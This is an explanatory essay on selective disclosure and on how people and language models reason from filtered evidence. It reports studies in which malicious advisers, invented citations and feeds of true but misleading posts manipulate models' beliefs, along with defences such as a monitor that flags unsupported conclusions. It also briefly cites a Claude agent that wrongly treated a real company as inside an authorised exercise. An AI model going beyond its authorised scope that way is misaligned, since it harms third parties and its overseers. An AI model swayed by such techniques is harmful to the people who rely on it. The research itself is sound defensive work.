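| 4 | 8.9% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In each row but the last, the best-placed advocate gains by leaving the group that shows three positives. Even an advocate with four positives, whose complete results make the treatment look poor, does better by revealing them than by letting the receiver mistake him for someone with three. At the end, only advocates with exactly three positives still show three, and the receiver draws the right conclusion about them. The exactly-three rule has become the every-positive rule, even though no law required disclosure.

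### Where the unravelling stops

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the seller cannot lie, buyers can check his statements at no cost, disclosure is free, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom notes that his basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Signatures on the individual results cannot show that nothing was left out.

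Cost is one obstacle. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, each apple is worth $1, and certifying the number costs the seller $5. A seller with eight apples would get $8 for a certified box and keep $3. He does better by staying silent if buyers will pay more than $3 for an unlabelled box. In equilibrium, sellers with fewer than about ten apples stay silent. Their boxes hold about five apples on average, so buyers pay about $5 for them. A seller with exactly ten is indifferent, since he would also keep $5 after certifying.

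*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows, however, that companies may still disclose everything despite the cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. A company that stayed silent would then be grouped with the worst cases, and avoiding that can be worth the cost of disclosure.

When proof would be too expensive, a seller can sometimes stake money on the outcome. A car maker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdown. Grossman shows that buyers should then be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. His argument assumes that both sides can later observe the outcome and that buyers cannot cause the breakdown themselves. Similarly, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss tells a client something about the case without explaining the law.

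The seller may also have no information to disclose. If buyers think there is an even chance that the seller never counted the apples, silence no longer proves that the box is empty, because a seller who found few apples can pass for one who never counted. If certification is free and the other assumptions stay the same, unlabelled boxes sell for about $41, and every seller who knows that his box holds fewer than 41 apples keeps quiet.

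In the treatment example, suppose the receiver knows that the advocate shows every positive result, but thinks it equally likely that he ran three trials or ten. Three positives could then be three out of three or three out of ten, and the probability that the treatment works is 54.5%, up from 3.3% when the receiver knows there were ten trials. Milgrom mentions the case where the number of results can't be verified as a promising subject, but does not analyse it. This doubt about the number of trials is one reason unpublished drug trials matter so much, and a public register of trials would remove it.

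Bertomeu and colleagues treat having nothing to disclose as an infinite cost of disclosure. In their model, each company knows its own cost but investors don't. They tested the model on earnings forecasts that managers had chosen to publish. Many of these forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models with a fixed, known cost would rule out. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely, so an investor cannot tell whether a silent company has bad results or just a high cost of disclosure.

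Unravelling also fails if receivers are not sceptical. Buyers who assume that an unlabelled box holds the average number of apples will pay $50 for it. Every seller with fewer than 50 apples will then keep quiet, and their unlabelled boxes will hold about 25 apples on average. The apples argument therefore describes how a rational buyer should respond to silence, and whether people and language models respond that way is an empirical question.

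Even a fully sceptical receiver faces a similar problem if their attention is limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. If our receiver can read only three results, an advocate with ten positive results cannot distinguish himself from an advocate with three, so the unravelling never starts and confidence stays at 61.8%. Sources face the same limit when an AI system reads only a handful of documents for each question.

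Finally, some senders gain nothing from being fully understood. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a customer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she did, the monopolist would charge her exactly that amount. The paper shows that in such cases almost any degree of disclosure can be stable, including none. The monopolist would be wrong to treat her silence as bad news about her.

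### A limit on reasoning about an honest speaker

All these calculations assume that the receiver can work out what each possible reporting rule implies. That is easy with ten trials but can quickly become impractical. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of sick and healthy people, and the system must also consider what its informants would say about each one.

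Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the difficulty goes beyond size. Even a listener who trusts a speaker completely, and who can predict the speaker's next statement, may be unable to draw all the conclusions that Bayesian reasoning requires. He labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and offers a proof sketch, so it should be read as an informal argument rather than a finished theorem. It concerns a listener who hears a series of statements and has four properties:

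- *A rich set of hypotheses.* For any list of statements that a computer program could generate, the listener gives some probability, however small, to the speaker reading out that list.
- *Trust in the speaker's honesty.* The listener gives "the speaker claims X at this time" exactly the same probability as "the speaker claims X at this time, and X is true".
- *Minimal consistency.* The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
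- *Computable beliefs.* A program could calculate the listener's probability for any statement.

Demski argues that no listener can have all four properties, though each looks modest. Minimal consistency, for instance, requires no knowledge of mathematics, and someone who gave every statement a probability of 50% would satisfy it.

The proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all the theorems of these axioms by working through every possible proof. The listener must therefore give some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is reading out this list. If the speaker does so, each statement fits the hypothesis, rival hypotheses fail one by one, and after finitely many statements the listener's confidence in it passes 50% and reaches, say, 60%.

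For any given theorem, the listener now assigns at least 60% probability to the speaker eventually claiming it. Because the listener trusts the speaker, the listener must also assign at least 60% probability to each theorem being true, including theorems nobody has mentioned yet. If arithmetic disproves a statement, its negation is a theorem, so by minimal consistency the statement's probability is at most 40%.

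Anyone who could compute the listener's beliefs could therefore sort theorems from disprovable statements by checking whether the listener gives each one a probability above or below 50%. But logicians have proved that, if arithmetic is consistent, no program can sort them all correctly and still return an answer for every statement. A program that searches for proofs and disproofs would run forever on some statements, because they have neither. So the listener's beliefs cannot be computable.

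One objection is that the listener might be mistaken about which statements are theorems, and so might give an unmentioned theorem a probability of 1%. Demski replies that this would violate the assumption of trust, because a listener who expects an honest speaker to assert something cannot also think it is probably false.

Another objection is that the result only restates the familiar problem that nobody has a perfect model of another person. Demski disagrees, because the assumptions allow the listener's hypotheses to include a perfect model of the speaker. The speaker in the proof follows a simple program. The trouble comes from what the speaker's statements imply about the world.

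According to a third objection, the problem comes from asking the listener to reason now about everything an endless process will ever produce. Demski accepts much of this, but answers that standard Bayesian theory leaves no alternative. If a hypothesis implies a statement, the theory requires the listener's beliefs to reflect that immediately, however long it takes to work out. He also concedes that, as a research contribution, the argument might be better framed as a negative result about one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

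Demski still maintains that the argument raises a problem for the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. A real receiver can avoid the problem by giving up one of the four properties, most easily the rich set of hypotheses. Someone judging the treatment needs to consider only a few reporting rules and can compute the consequences of each in a few lines.

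## What people and language models do with selected evidence

The unravelling argument works only if receivers treat missing evidence as informative. Many people do not, even when they know exactly how a source chose what to show them. They draw conclusions from a selected sample as if it were random, which economists call selection neglect.

### An experiment with hidden numbers

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant first saw one of the six numbers, chosen at random, and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side the participant had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added randomly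 chosen numbers from the other side to reach three. It hid the rest, much as a news feed might leave out stories that its reader would disagree with.

Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70.

In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 130, 70, 70 and 90. Participants who saw the 150 first and guessed high were then shown 110, 130 and one 70. The four visible numbers average 115, but counting each of the two hidden numbers as 70 lowers the estimate to 100, the best possible with this information. The median answer was 110. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 100. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from having to think of the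 hidden numbers unprompted.

Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is the average of the visible numbers alone. The mean score was 0.49, but few people consistently scored near the middle. Across three versions of the experiment, about 60% of the 224 participants fitted one of the two extremes best. Of the 150 who were not approximately rational, 51 ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Most of the others were inconsistent from task to task.

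Enke concludes that many people never thought of the hidden numbers. Arithmetic was a smaller obstacle, since almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when he asked for the expected average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10, and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Neglect also fell by 0.25 to 0.29 when the sums were easier, with all the high numbers set to 130 instead of values such as 104 and 148, although every hidden number was a 70 in both versions. Practice with feedback made no difference, perhaps because participants learned from the true average that they were wrong but not why.

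### When the rule is unknown

Participants in Enke's experiment knew the rule. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about it. Each student in their Spanish study faced a virtual urn of 100 balls. The number of red balls was equally likely to be 10, 40 or 60. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but each blue ball only 10% of the time. The student then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red.

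This rule distorts the sample. If the urn has 40 red balls, five draws contain an average of two red balls and three blue ones. The computer shows all the red balls drawn but an average of only 0.3 blue ones, so about 87% of the balls shown are red. Even if the urn has only 10 red balls, more than half of those shown are red.

There were 62 students in each of three conditions. About a third of guesses should have been for 60 red balls.

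| What students knew | Guesses that the urn held 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

Selection neglect disappeared when students knew the rule, probably because this rule is easy to correct for. The computer shows every red ball and draws five balls a round, so a student only has to count the red ones. Enke's task required more work, and his comparison of easy and hard sums suggests that the amount of work affects whether people correct for selection.

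Merely warning students that some draws were hidden helped little. It also did not make them cautious, since students who did not know the rule were as confident as those who did. Their confidence grew over the ten rounds, even though they saw more red balls than random draws from any of the three urns could plausibly produce. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking followed the visible sample more closely and so were more likely to overestimate.

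López-Pérez and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of logic, because a perfect Bayesian who felt almost sure that the sample was random would make the same guesses. They suspect that people who don't know the selection rule find the range of possibilities unmanageable and simplify by assuming that there is no selection.

An AI system that reads the web is in much the same position as the students who knew that some draws were hidden, but not which. Its training data contains plenty of material about search rankings and publication bias, so it has general warnings about selection, but nobody gives it the rule that selected the ten pages in front of it. The students had one advantage over it, because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red, so a screen full of red balls was a clue that something was wrong. There is often no such limit on how favourable a set of genuine web pages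 could be.

### Judging the speaker

A receiver who cannot find out how the evidence was selected can still consider who is reporting it. Epistemic vigilance means evaluating both the content of a message and its source, and discounting sources that lack competence or have a motive to mislead. It differs from general distrust because a vigilant listener still accepts claims that survive scrutiny.

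Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take motives into account. They compared the models with a rational listener who assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener uses the recommendation to infer how good the product probably is. Praise from a close friend who earns nothing should count for much more than praise from a stranger on a large commission.

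The researchers asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was and how much the speaker stood to gain, and calculated what a rational listener with those opinions would think of the product. They compared the result with the model's own judgement. In short invented scenarios, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time that did not use extended reasoning, including GPT-4o. When three of the four judged real sponsorship segments from 300 YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, no correlation exceeded 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31.

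These models are now old. The low correlations may also exaggerate the models' gullibility. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been responding to signs of competence, which the rational listener ignores.

Newer models are still easy to mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, picking the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer. When the adviser secretly tried to steer the models away from it, their success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points, from a baseline of around 70%. With a helpful adviser, it rose by 19.9 points. There were only 24 tasks, so the differences between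 individual models are not very informative, but the overall drop is large.

The models could often identify the bad advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave an average of −0.47 for the malicious adviser and 0.54 for the helpful one. Enke's participants had a similar problem. Most could calculate what the hidden numbers would average, but many did not think to do so.

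Robinson and colleagues therefore built a program that makes the model evaluate advice before acting. In separate conversations, the program prompts the model to say what it would do without advice and how good the advised action is. It then uses the second answer to update its trust in the adviser. The program raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, while a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18.1 points.

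Both remedies made the models worse at using good advice, lowering success with the helpful adviser by 17.2 and 15.6 points. The drop results from how the program calculates trust. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + 0.25*v*² if the model gives the first piece of advice a positive rating *v*. The program overrides the model's own choice only if trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate without help. If that rate is 70%, *v* would have to be about 0.9 for the program to override the model after one piece of advice.

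A model can therefore become harder to fool without becoming any better at telling good advice from bad. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the two separately. They took questions that a model had answered consistently and had a simulated user dispute the answer. Where the model had been right, the user pushed a wrong answer, and where it had been wrong, the user pushed the right one. Their measure of discrimination is

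*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of correct challenges the model gives in to, *F* is the share of incorrect ones, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones scores 1.68. One that gives in to both equally often scores 0, however stubborn or compliant it is.

The two GPT-6 models tested scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. More forceful wording had little effect. Citing a textbook that the model could not look up made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling when the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised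 the real ones should have done better with the citations.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination or rested on something they could check. GPT-6 Luna and Llama then changed their answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong. Only Llama got better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, and part of that improvement may be a statistical artefact, because it had given in almost every time before.

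The models did better when they had a fact to rely on. In a second study, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

### Trusting the name on the page

Models also favour some sources because of their names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked twelve models to choose one of three news articles on each of 3,855 events. The three articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist names. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little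 to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

Most of those models were small or old, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar preferences in newer models that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They looked at pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. If the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better item from one it tended to avoid, the model picked the worse item 68% of the time. With the sources the other way round, it did so 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians.)

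Some reliance on a source's reputation is sensible, because its record is useful evidence when the content leaves a question open. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Relying on reputation becomes a problem when people or models still decide by the source's name after the content has answered the question.

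Models can learn a preference from uneven training examples. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop offered the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop in 70–75% of cases where the two products were equally good. They showed no preference when the shops had offered the better product equally often in training. A digital signature would not correct such a preference.

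### The same evidence in a different order

An advocate who must disclose everything can still choose what comes first. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects a model's verdicts, using transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. They divided each trial into separate pieces of evidence and presented them to the model in three rounds. One condition began with the evidence most favourable to the prosecution, and the other reversed the order. After each round, the model decided whether to convict.

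Cheng and colleagues found that all six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first. The order should not have affected the verdict, because the models had seen the same evidence by the end. The effect persisted even when the models were told to update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Cheng and colleagues think the models commit to an early impression and then discount weaker evidence against it. If so, a system that reads search results from top to bottom could reach a different conclusion when the ranking changes, even if it reads every page.

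### Inferring what the source left out

Discounting what a suspect speaker says is a different skill from working out what the speaker withheld. Suppose the advocate ran ten trials, got three positive results, and shows only those three. A receiver who merely distrusts him will at most ignore the results and stay at 50% confidence that the treatment works, while one who considers the seven missing results will drop to 3.3%. Discounting cannot produce that answer, because the evidence against the treatment is in what the advocate did not show. The advocate may also be honest and competent, in which case even a vigilant receiver has no reason to discount the results.

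None of these studies directly tests whether language models can make this second kind of inference. Wu and colleagues varied the speaker's motives, but there were no unreported results for the model to infer. The malicious adviser in Robinson and colleagues' tasks gave bad advice and was not limited to selected truths. Yi found that models struggle to identify omission as the reason a message misleads. This suggests that they may find the inference hard, but estimating what was omitted is a different task from identifying an omission.

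The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who noticed that some models favoured a preferred shop when a shopper specified a price and the search result did not mention one. The models justified choosing that shop's product by saying that the shop usually has low prices, whereas a sceptical buyer faced with an unlabelled box of apples assumes the worst. The comparison is imperfect, because the shops had not necessarily left the price out to hide it, and a shop's usual prices are a reasonable guide to a missing one.

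To see how much the missing price mattered, the researchers gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from a shop the model tended to avoid. The models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered these rates by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the shop did not affect the price changed the rates by about one point at most.

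Researchers could easily adapt Enke's experiment to test a language model directly. They could give the model the visible numbers and the exact rule, then see whether its estimate is closer to 115 or 100. They could repeat the test without the rule, and with the numbers replaced by signed laboratory reports or product reviews. A model might well pass the version with numbers, because it resembles a textbook exercise, but fail the one with reviews, because nothing in the prompt suggests a calculation.

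## Rumours assembled from true posts

People who neglect selection overlook something that the source left out, but a receiver can also go wrong by adding something that no source said. Suppose a landlord asks a tenant whether he has paid the rent, and the tenant replies, "I went to the bank this morning." He went only to ask about a loan, but the landlord infers that he paid. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading someone with true statements.

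Two papers from a group based mainly at the University of Liverpool test whether language models make the landlord's mistake when they read social media. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) describes the problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) adds more experiments and a possible defence. Products such as X's Grok Bot and Reddit's AI search already summarise posts, so the mistake could affect many people.

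The January paper separates the truth of each piece of evidence from the truth of the conclusion. A piece of evidence *e* is locally true if it is fully consistent with what really happened, written *G*\*:

P(*e* | *G*\*) = 1.

A body of evidence *E* amounts to a "global lie" if it makes a reader believe a fabricated hypothesis *H*<sub>f</sub> more strongly than the real one, *H*<sub>r</sub>:

P(*H*<sub>f</sub> | *E*) > P(*H*<sub>r</sub> | *E*).

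Both conditions can hold at once. The second condition uses the reader's own probabilities, so the same true posts may mislead one reader but not a more careful one.

In November, the researchers changed the second condition. It now required only that the model accept a conclusion the evidence does not establish, whether or not the conclusion is true. This suits the question of justification better, since a lucky guess about a coin toss is unjustified even when it is correct.

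Hu and colleagues call the mistake narrative overfitting. A model reads scattered facts, connects them into a story, and then treats those connections as if somebody had reported them. This can happen without anyone deceiving the model. They cite a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorised cybersecurity exercise. The company's name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that anyone had authorised the agent to include the company.

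### The officer who was not the first victim

On 7 January 2015, two gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo. A rumour spread that the first victim was a police officer, Ahmed Merabet. In fact, the gunmen killed a maintenance worker in the lobby, then ten people upstairs, before killing Merabet in the street.

In the November paper's main example, a model reads seven posts about the attack. They place Merabet at the scene as the attack begins, mention that #JeSuisAhmed is trending, and later report his death. The model accepts that he was the first victim. Its stated reason is that the "timeline suggests early encounter".

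The posts support the claims that Merabet was there near the start and that he died. The conclusion also requires that nobody died before him, which no post supports. The model wrongly inferred the order of deaths from his early appearance in the story. If a reader knew only that he was one of twelve people killed, the chance that he was the first would be one in twelve. His early presence might raise that chance, but by how much depends on where the gunmen and the other victims were, which the posts leave out.

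In some of the examples, the model has less to add to the posts. According to the January paper, the posts about Merabet called him "the first to confront the attackers", which is close to calling him the first victim once the reader learns that he died. In another example, from the siege of a Sydney café in 2014, the model accepts that there were 13 hostages. There were 18, ten of them customers and eight employees, according to *Is Dynamic Rumor Detection on social media Viable?* (2021). The posts gave 13 as a count of people without calling them hostages, but the count appeared among reports about hostages, where most readers would also take it to mean hostages.

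These near-statements are probably not the main reason for the results. For 158 of the rumours, Hu and colleagues used a classifier to check whether any single post would prove the rumour if the post were accurate. It found such a post in only ten of the feeds (6.3%). If the classifier was right about those ten, either the post was inaccurate or the rumour was true.

### How often the models accepted a rumour

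The rumours come from PHEME, a collection of journalist-labelled Twitter conversations about breaking news. The researchers used six events from 2014 and 2015: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner, and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view. They report 1,090 target rumours and 4,950 factual items for building the feeds.

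For each target, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, selected material about the same event and arranged it into a short series of posts under different account names. The model was not allowed to present the rumour as fact, and an automated check rejected details that were not in the source items. The experiment was a simulation and used no live accounts. An integrity check on these posts would find nothing wrong, because the reader receives each one exactly as its account published it.

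The model under test first read the posts without the rumour, then reported the main claim it inferred from them and its confidence in that claim. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They repeated this five times for each target.

| Model | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
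| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 76.8% |

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The posts seem to be responsible, since the models were not just repeating rumours from their training data. In a smaller test, three models accepted between 0% and 5.5% of the rumours without the posts, and between 57.2% and 89.0% with them. The way the posts were arranged also mattered. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full method achieved 77.0% acceptance, while a simple version that used a single prompt achieved 26.8%.

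The models tested in both papers are old by the standards of December 2026, and none comes close to the strongest now available. The newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025 and was a small model even then. The others were released between March 2024 and April 2025. Some results suggest that newer models would do better. Each new generation of Claude Haiku accepted fewer rumours, and the largest GPT-4.1 model accepted fewer than its smaller versions. But among the Qwen models, the larger ones accepted more.

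There is little evidence for the January paper's claim that better reasoning makes models more susceptible. Asking two small models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumours raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points, according to the November figures, but the GPT-4.1 results suggest the opposite.

Low acceptance does not necessarily show good judgement either, because the main experiment included no targets that the posts supported, and a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The models also had to answer "true" or "false" and could not say that the evidence was insufficient. Some of the "true" answers may have come from models that found a rumour likely and would have given a weaker answer if they could.

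### A rumour may be true

A rumour in PHEME is a claim that nobody had verified when it was posted, so these results do not show that the models believed 1,090 falsehoods. According to the labels published in *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018), journalists had marked 402 of the 1,090 targets across the six events as false and 688 as unverified. For Ferguson, only 8 of 274 were marked false. The labels have not changed since, even where the facts later became clear; *ISBC* (2026) gives the same totals for the five largest events. They are also hard to assign. When one of the researchers, who had no professional training, labelled the rumour stories from those events, the labels matched the journalists' only 60–65% of the time.

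At least one of the rumours in the papers' examples was apparently true. After the Ottawa shooting, people on Twitter wrote that the gunman was a convert to Islam, a claim the January paper marks as untrue. But Channel 4 reported at the time that government sources had called him a recent convert, and The Independent's article *Michael Zehaf-Bibeau* quotes "a fellow convert to Islam" who had befriended him at a mosque. One of the assembled posts also mentioned reports of a conversion. Four of the five readers accepted the claim, and it is hard to say they were wrong to.

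Of the 4,950 posts counted as true, journalists had confirmed 1,008. The other 3,942 were "non-rumours", which Kochkina and colleagues define as all other circulating information. Most of these are probably accurate, but nobody had checked them one by one.

Judging by the percentages, the main results also seem to rest on far fewer than 1,090 separate claims. For the rumours about Putin, every GPT model's acceptance rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, as it would be with six claims read five times each. The 126 Putin targets listed in the paper would have produced 630 readings. Working backwards in the same way for the other five events gives 158 claims in total, which is the size of the deduplicated set that Hu and colleagues use later in the paper. Removing duplicates would make sense, because many PHEME conversations repeat the same story. If duplicates were removed, the acceptance rates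 would still hold but would be less precise, especially for Putin.

None of this justifies the model's conclusion about Merabet, which was false and drawn from evidence that left the order of deaths open. The doubts matter more when a claim is unverified and the posts make it fairly likely. The researchers count a conclusion as unsupported unless the evidence establishes it, but people are often justified in believing things that their evidence only makes probable. How probable suggestive posts make a rumour depends partly on the reporting rule, since somebody might have assembled equally suggestive posts for a false rumour.

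### Five readers of one feed

Most of the rumours passed an obvious safeguard, which is to take a majority vote. Hu and colleagues accepted a rumour when at least three of five readings by the same model endorsed it, and between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours met this threshold, depending on the model family.

Voting works when readers make different mistakes. Here, all five had read the same posts. If *F* is the feed and *R*₁ to *R*₅ are the five reports, then for someone who has already drawn everything there is to draw from the feed,

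P(rumour is true | *F*, *R*₁, …, *R*₅) = P(rumour is true | *F*).

The readers had no other access to the event, so what they write depends only on the feed and their own habits. Given the same feed, they would write the same thing whether the rumour was true or false. Their reports can still help another reader by pointing out something in the feed that he or she missed, but they cannot add evidence that the feed does not contain.

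Suppose a witness is twice as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at even odds, five independent witnesses who all report it raise its probability to 97%, because each report doubles the odds. If all five are repeating what one witness told them, the odds double only once, and the probability is 67%. Someone who mistakes the second situation for the first will be far too confident. The same mistake is possible when several AI agents answer from one shared set of search results.

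In single readings, the fourteen models accepted about 73% of the rumours on average. If every rumour had been equally persuasive and the readings had erred independently, majority votes would have accepted about 87%, because voting increases the error rate when most voters are wrong. The actual majority-vote rates stayed close to the single-reading rates, which suggests that the readers tended to be fooled by the same feeds.

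In a second arrangement, another model acted as a judge. It could see the original posts and the five reports, including their reasons and levels of confidence, and it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. Access to the evidence therefore did not fix the problem, though a stronger judge might have caught more mistakes. The judge was the 14B DeepSeek model, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as a reader.

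Hu and colleagues suggest that agents should record which posts support a conclusion and which connections the agent added. A judge could then see that all five reports about Merabet depend on the same missing step.

### Influencing a belief and supporting it

One way to look for that step is to find the post that does the most to persuade the model. The researchers measured a model's belief by the probability *p* that it would answer "true", which they converted to log-odds:

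*m* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*m* is measured in nats, where a probability of 50% corresponds to 0 and 90% to about 2.2. A post's "pull" is *m* when the model reads only that post, minus *m* when it reads nothing.

They then deleted the most influential post from each feed and compared the effect with deleting another post at random. The test used six small open models and 223 feeds that had already persuaded a different model. Deleting the most influential post lowered belief by an average of 2.73 nats more than deleting a random one. If the random deletion left a model 90% sure of a rumour, deleting the most influential post instead would leave it about 37% sure. The difference ranged from 0.08 nats for the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 for the largest Qwen model. Deleting the most influential post changed the verdict from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for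 a random post.

When the same posts were placed in ordinary reporting about the event, they had almost no effect on average, raising belief by 0.08 nats, with a margin of error that included zero. Their influence depended on the posts around them, as we would expect if readers were responding to a story.

A developer might hope to detect manipulation by measuring how much each post changes the model's belief, since a post with an unusual effect may have been put there to mislead. In the Twitter feeds, the effects of individual posts varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary reporting. In a random pair with one feed of each kind, the misleading feed showed more variation about 72% of the time.

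To see whether this was a sign of deception, Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could check every inference. If the posts in such a world report that A happened before B, and B before C, it follows that A happened before C. But if they report only that A happened before both B and C, the order of B and C remains open. Likewise, the posts about Merabet show that the attack began before he died and before the others died, but not who died first.

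In these worlds, sound and misleading narratives produced similar responses. Misleading narratives showed more variation in 28%, 41% and 51% of comparisons in three models, so the sound ones tended to vary more in two of the models. An alarm set to go off for only 10% of short, plain lists of facts would have wrongly flagged 81–100% of the sound narratives as attacks.

The alarm fails because influence is different from support. A post influences a particular reader if removing it would change that reader's belief. Support depends on what the posts imply, regardless of who reads them. Merabet's early appearance in the story influenced the model without supporting its conclusion. The reverse happened when Lei and Liu deleted the sentence that supported an answer and the model still gave the same answer, which it could produce without that sentence.

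A justified belief needs good evidence and must be based on that evidence. Ingrid had good evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but she ignored it and was swayed by a black cat instead. A deletion test can help to show what a belief is based on, but somebody still has to judge whether that basis is good.

### A monitor that looks for support

Hu and colleagues built a tool called the Grounded Monitor to make that judgement. Before a model decides whether to accept a claim, a classifier sorts each post by whether it would prove the claim if accurate, only suggests it, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts together strongly suggest the claim but no single post proves it.

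The monitor measures the push by counting the posts that prove or suggest the claim, subtracting those that count against it, and dividing the result by half the total number of posts, with that half rounded up. It caps the push at 1 and treats 0.5 or more as strong. Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed. Of six posts, four describe delayed flights and stranded passengers, and two are irrelevant. The push is 4 divided by 3, capped at 1. It is strong, but no post says that the airport has closed, so the alarm goes off. If a seventh post quotes an official closure notice, the push remains strong but the alarm stays silent.

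The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and for only 4.4% of the feeds of ordinary reports in the order they appeared. When it went off, the researchers warned the model that no post established the claim and allowed it to answer "uncertain". They tested this on four small Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 158 rumours and 80 true claims with posts assembled in the same way. The models' accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated the feeds again, the gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points.

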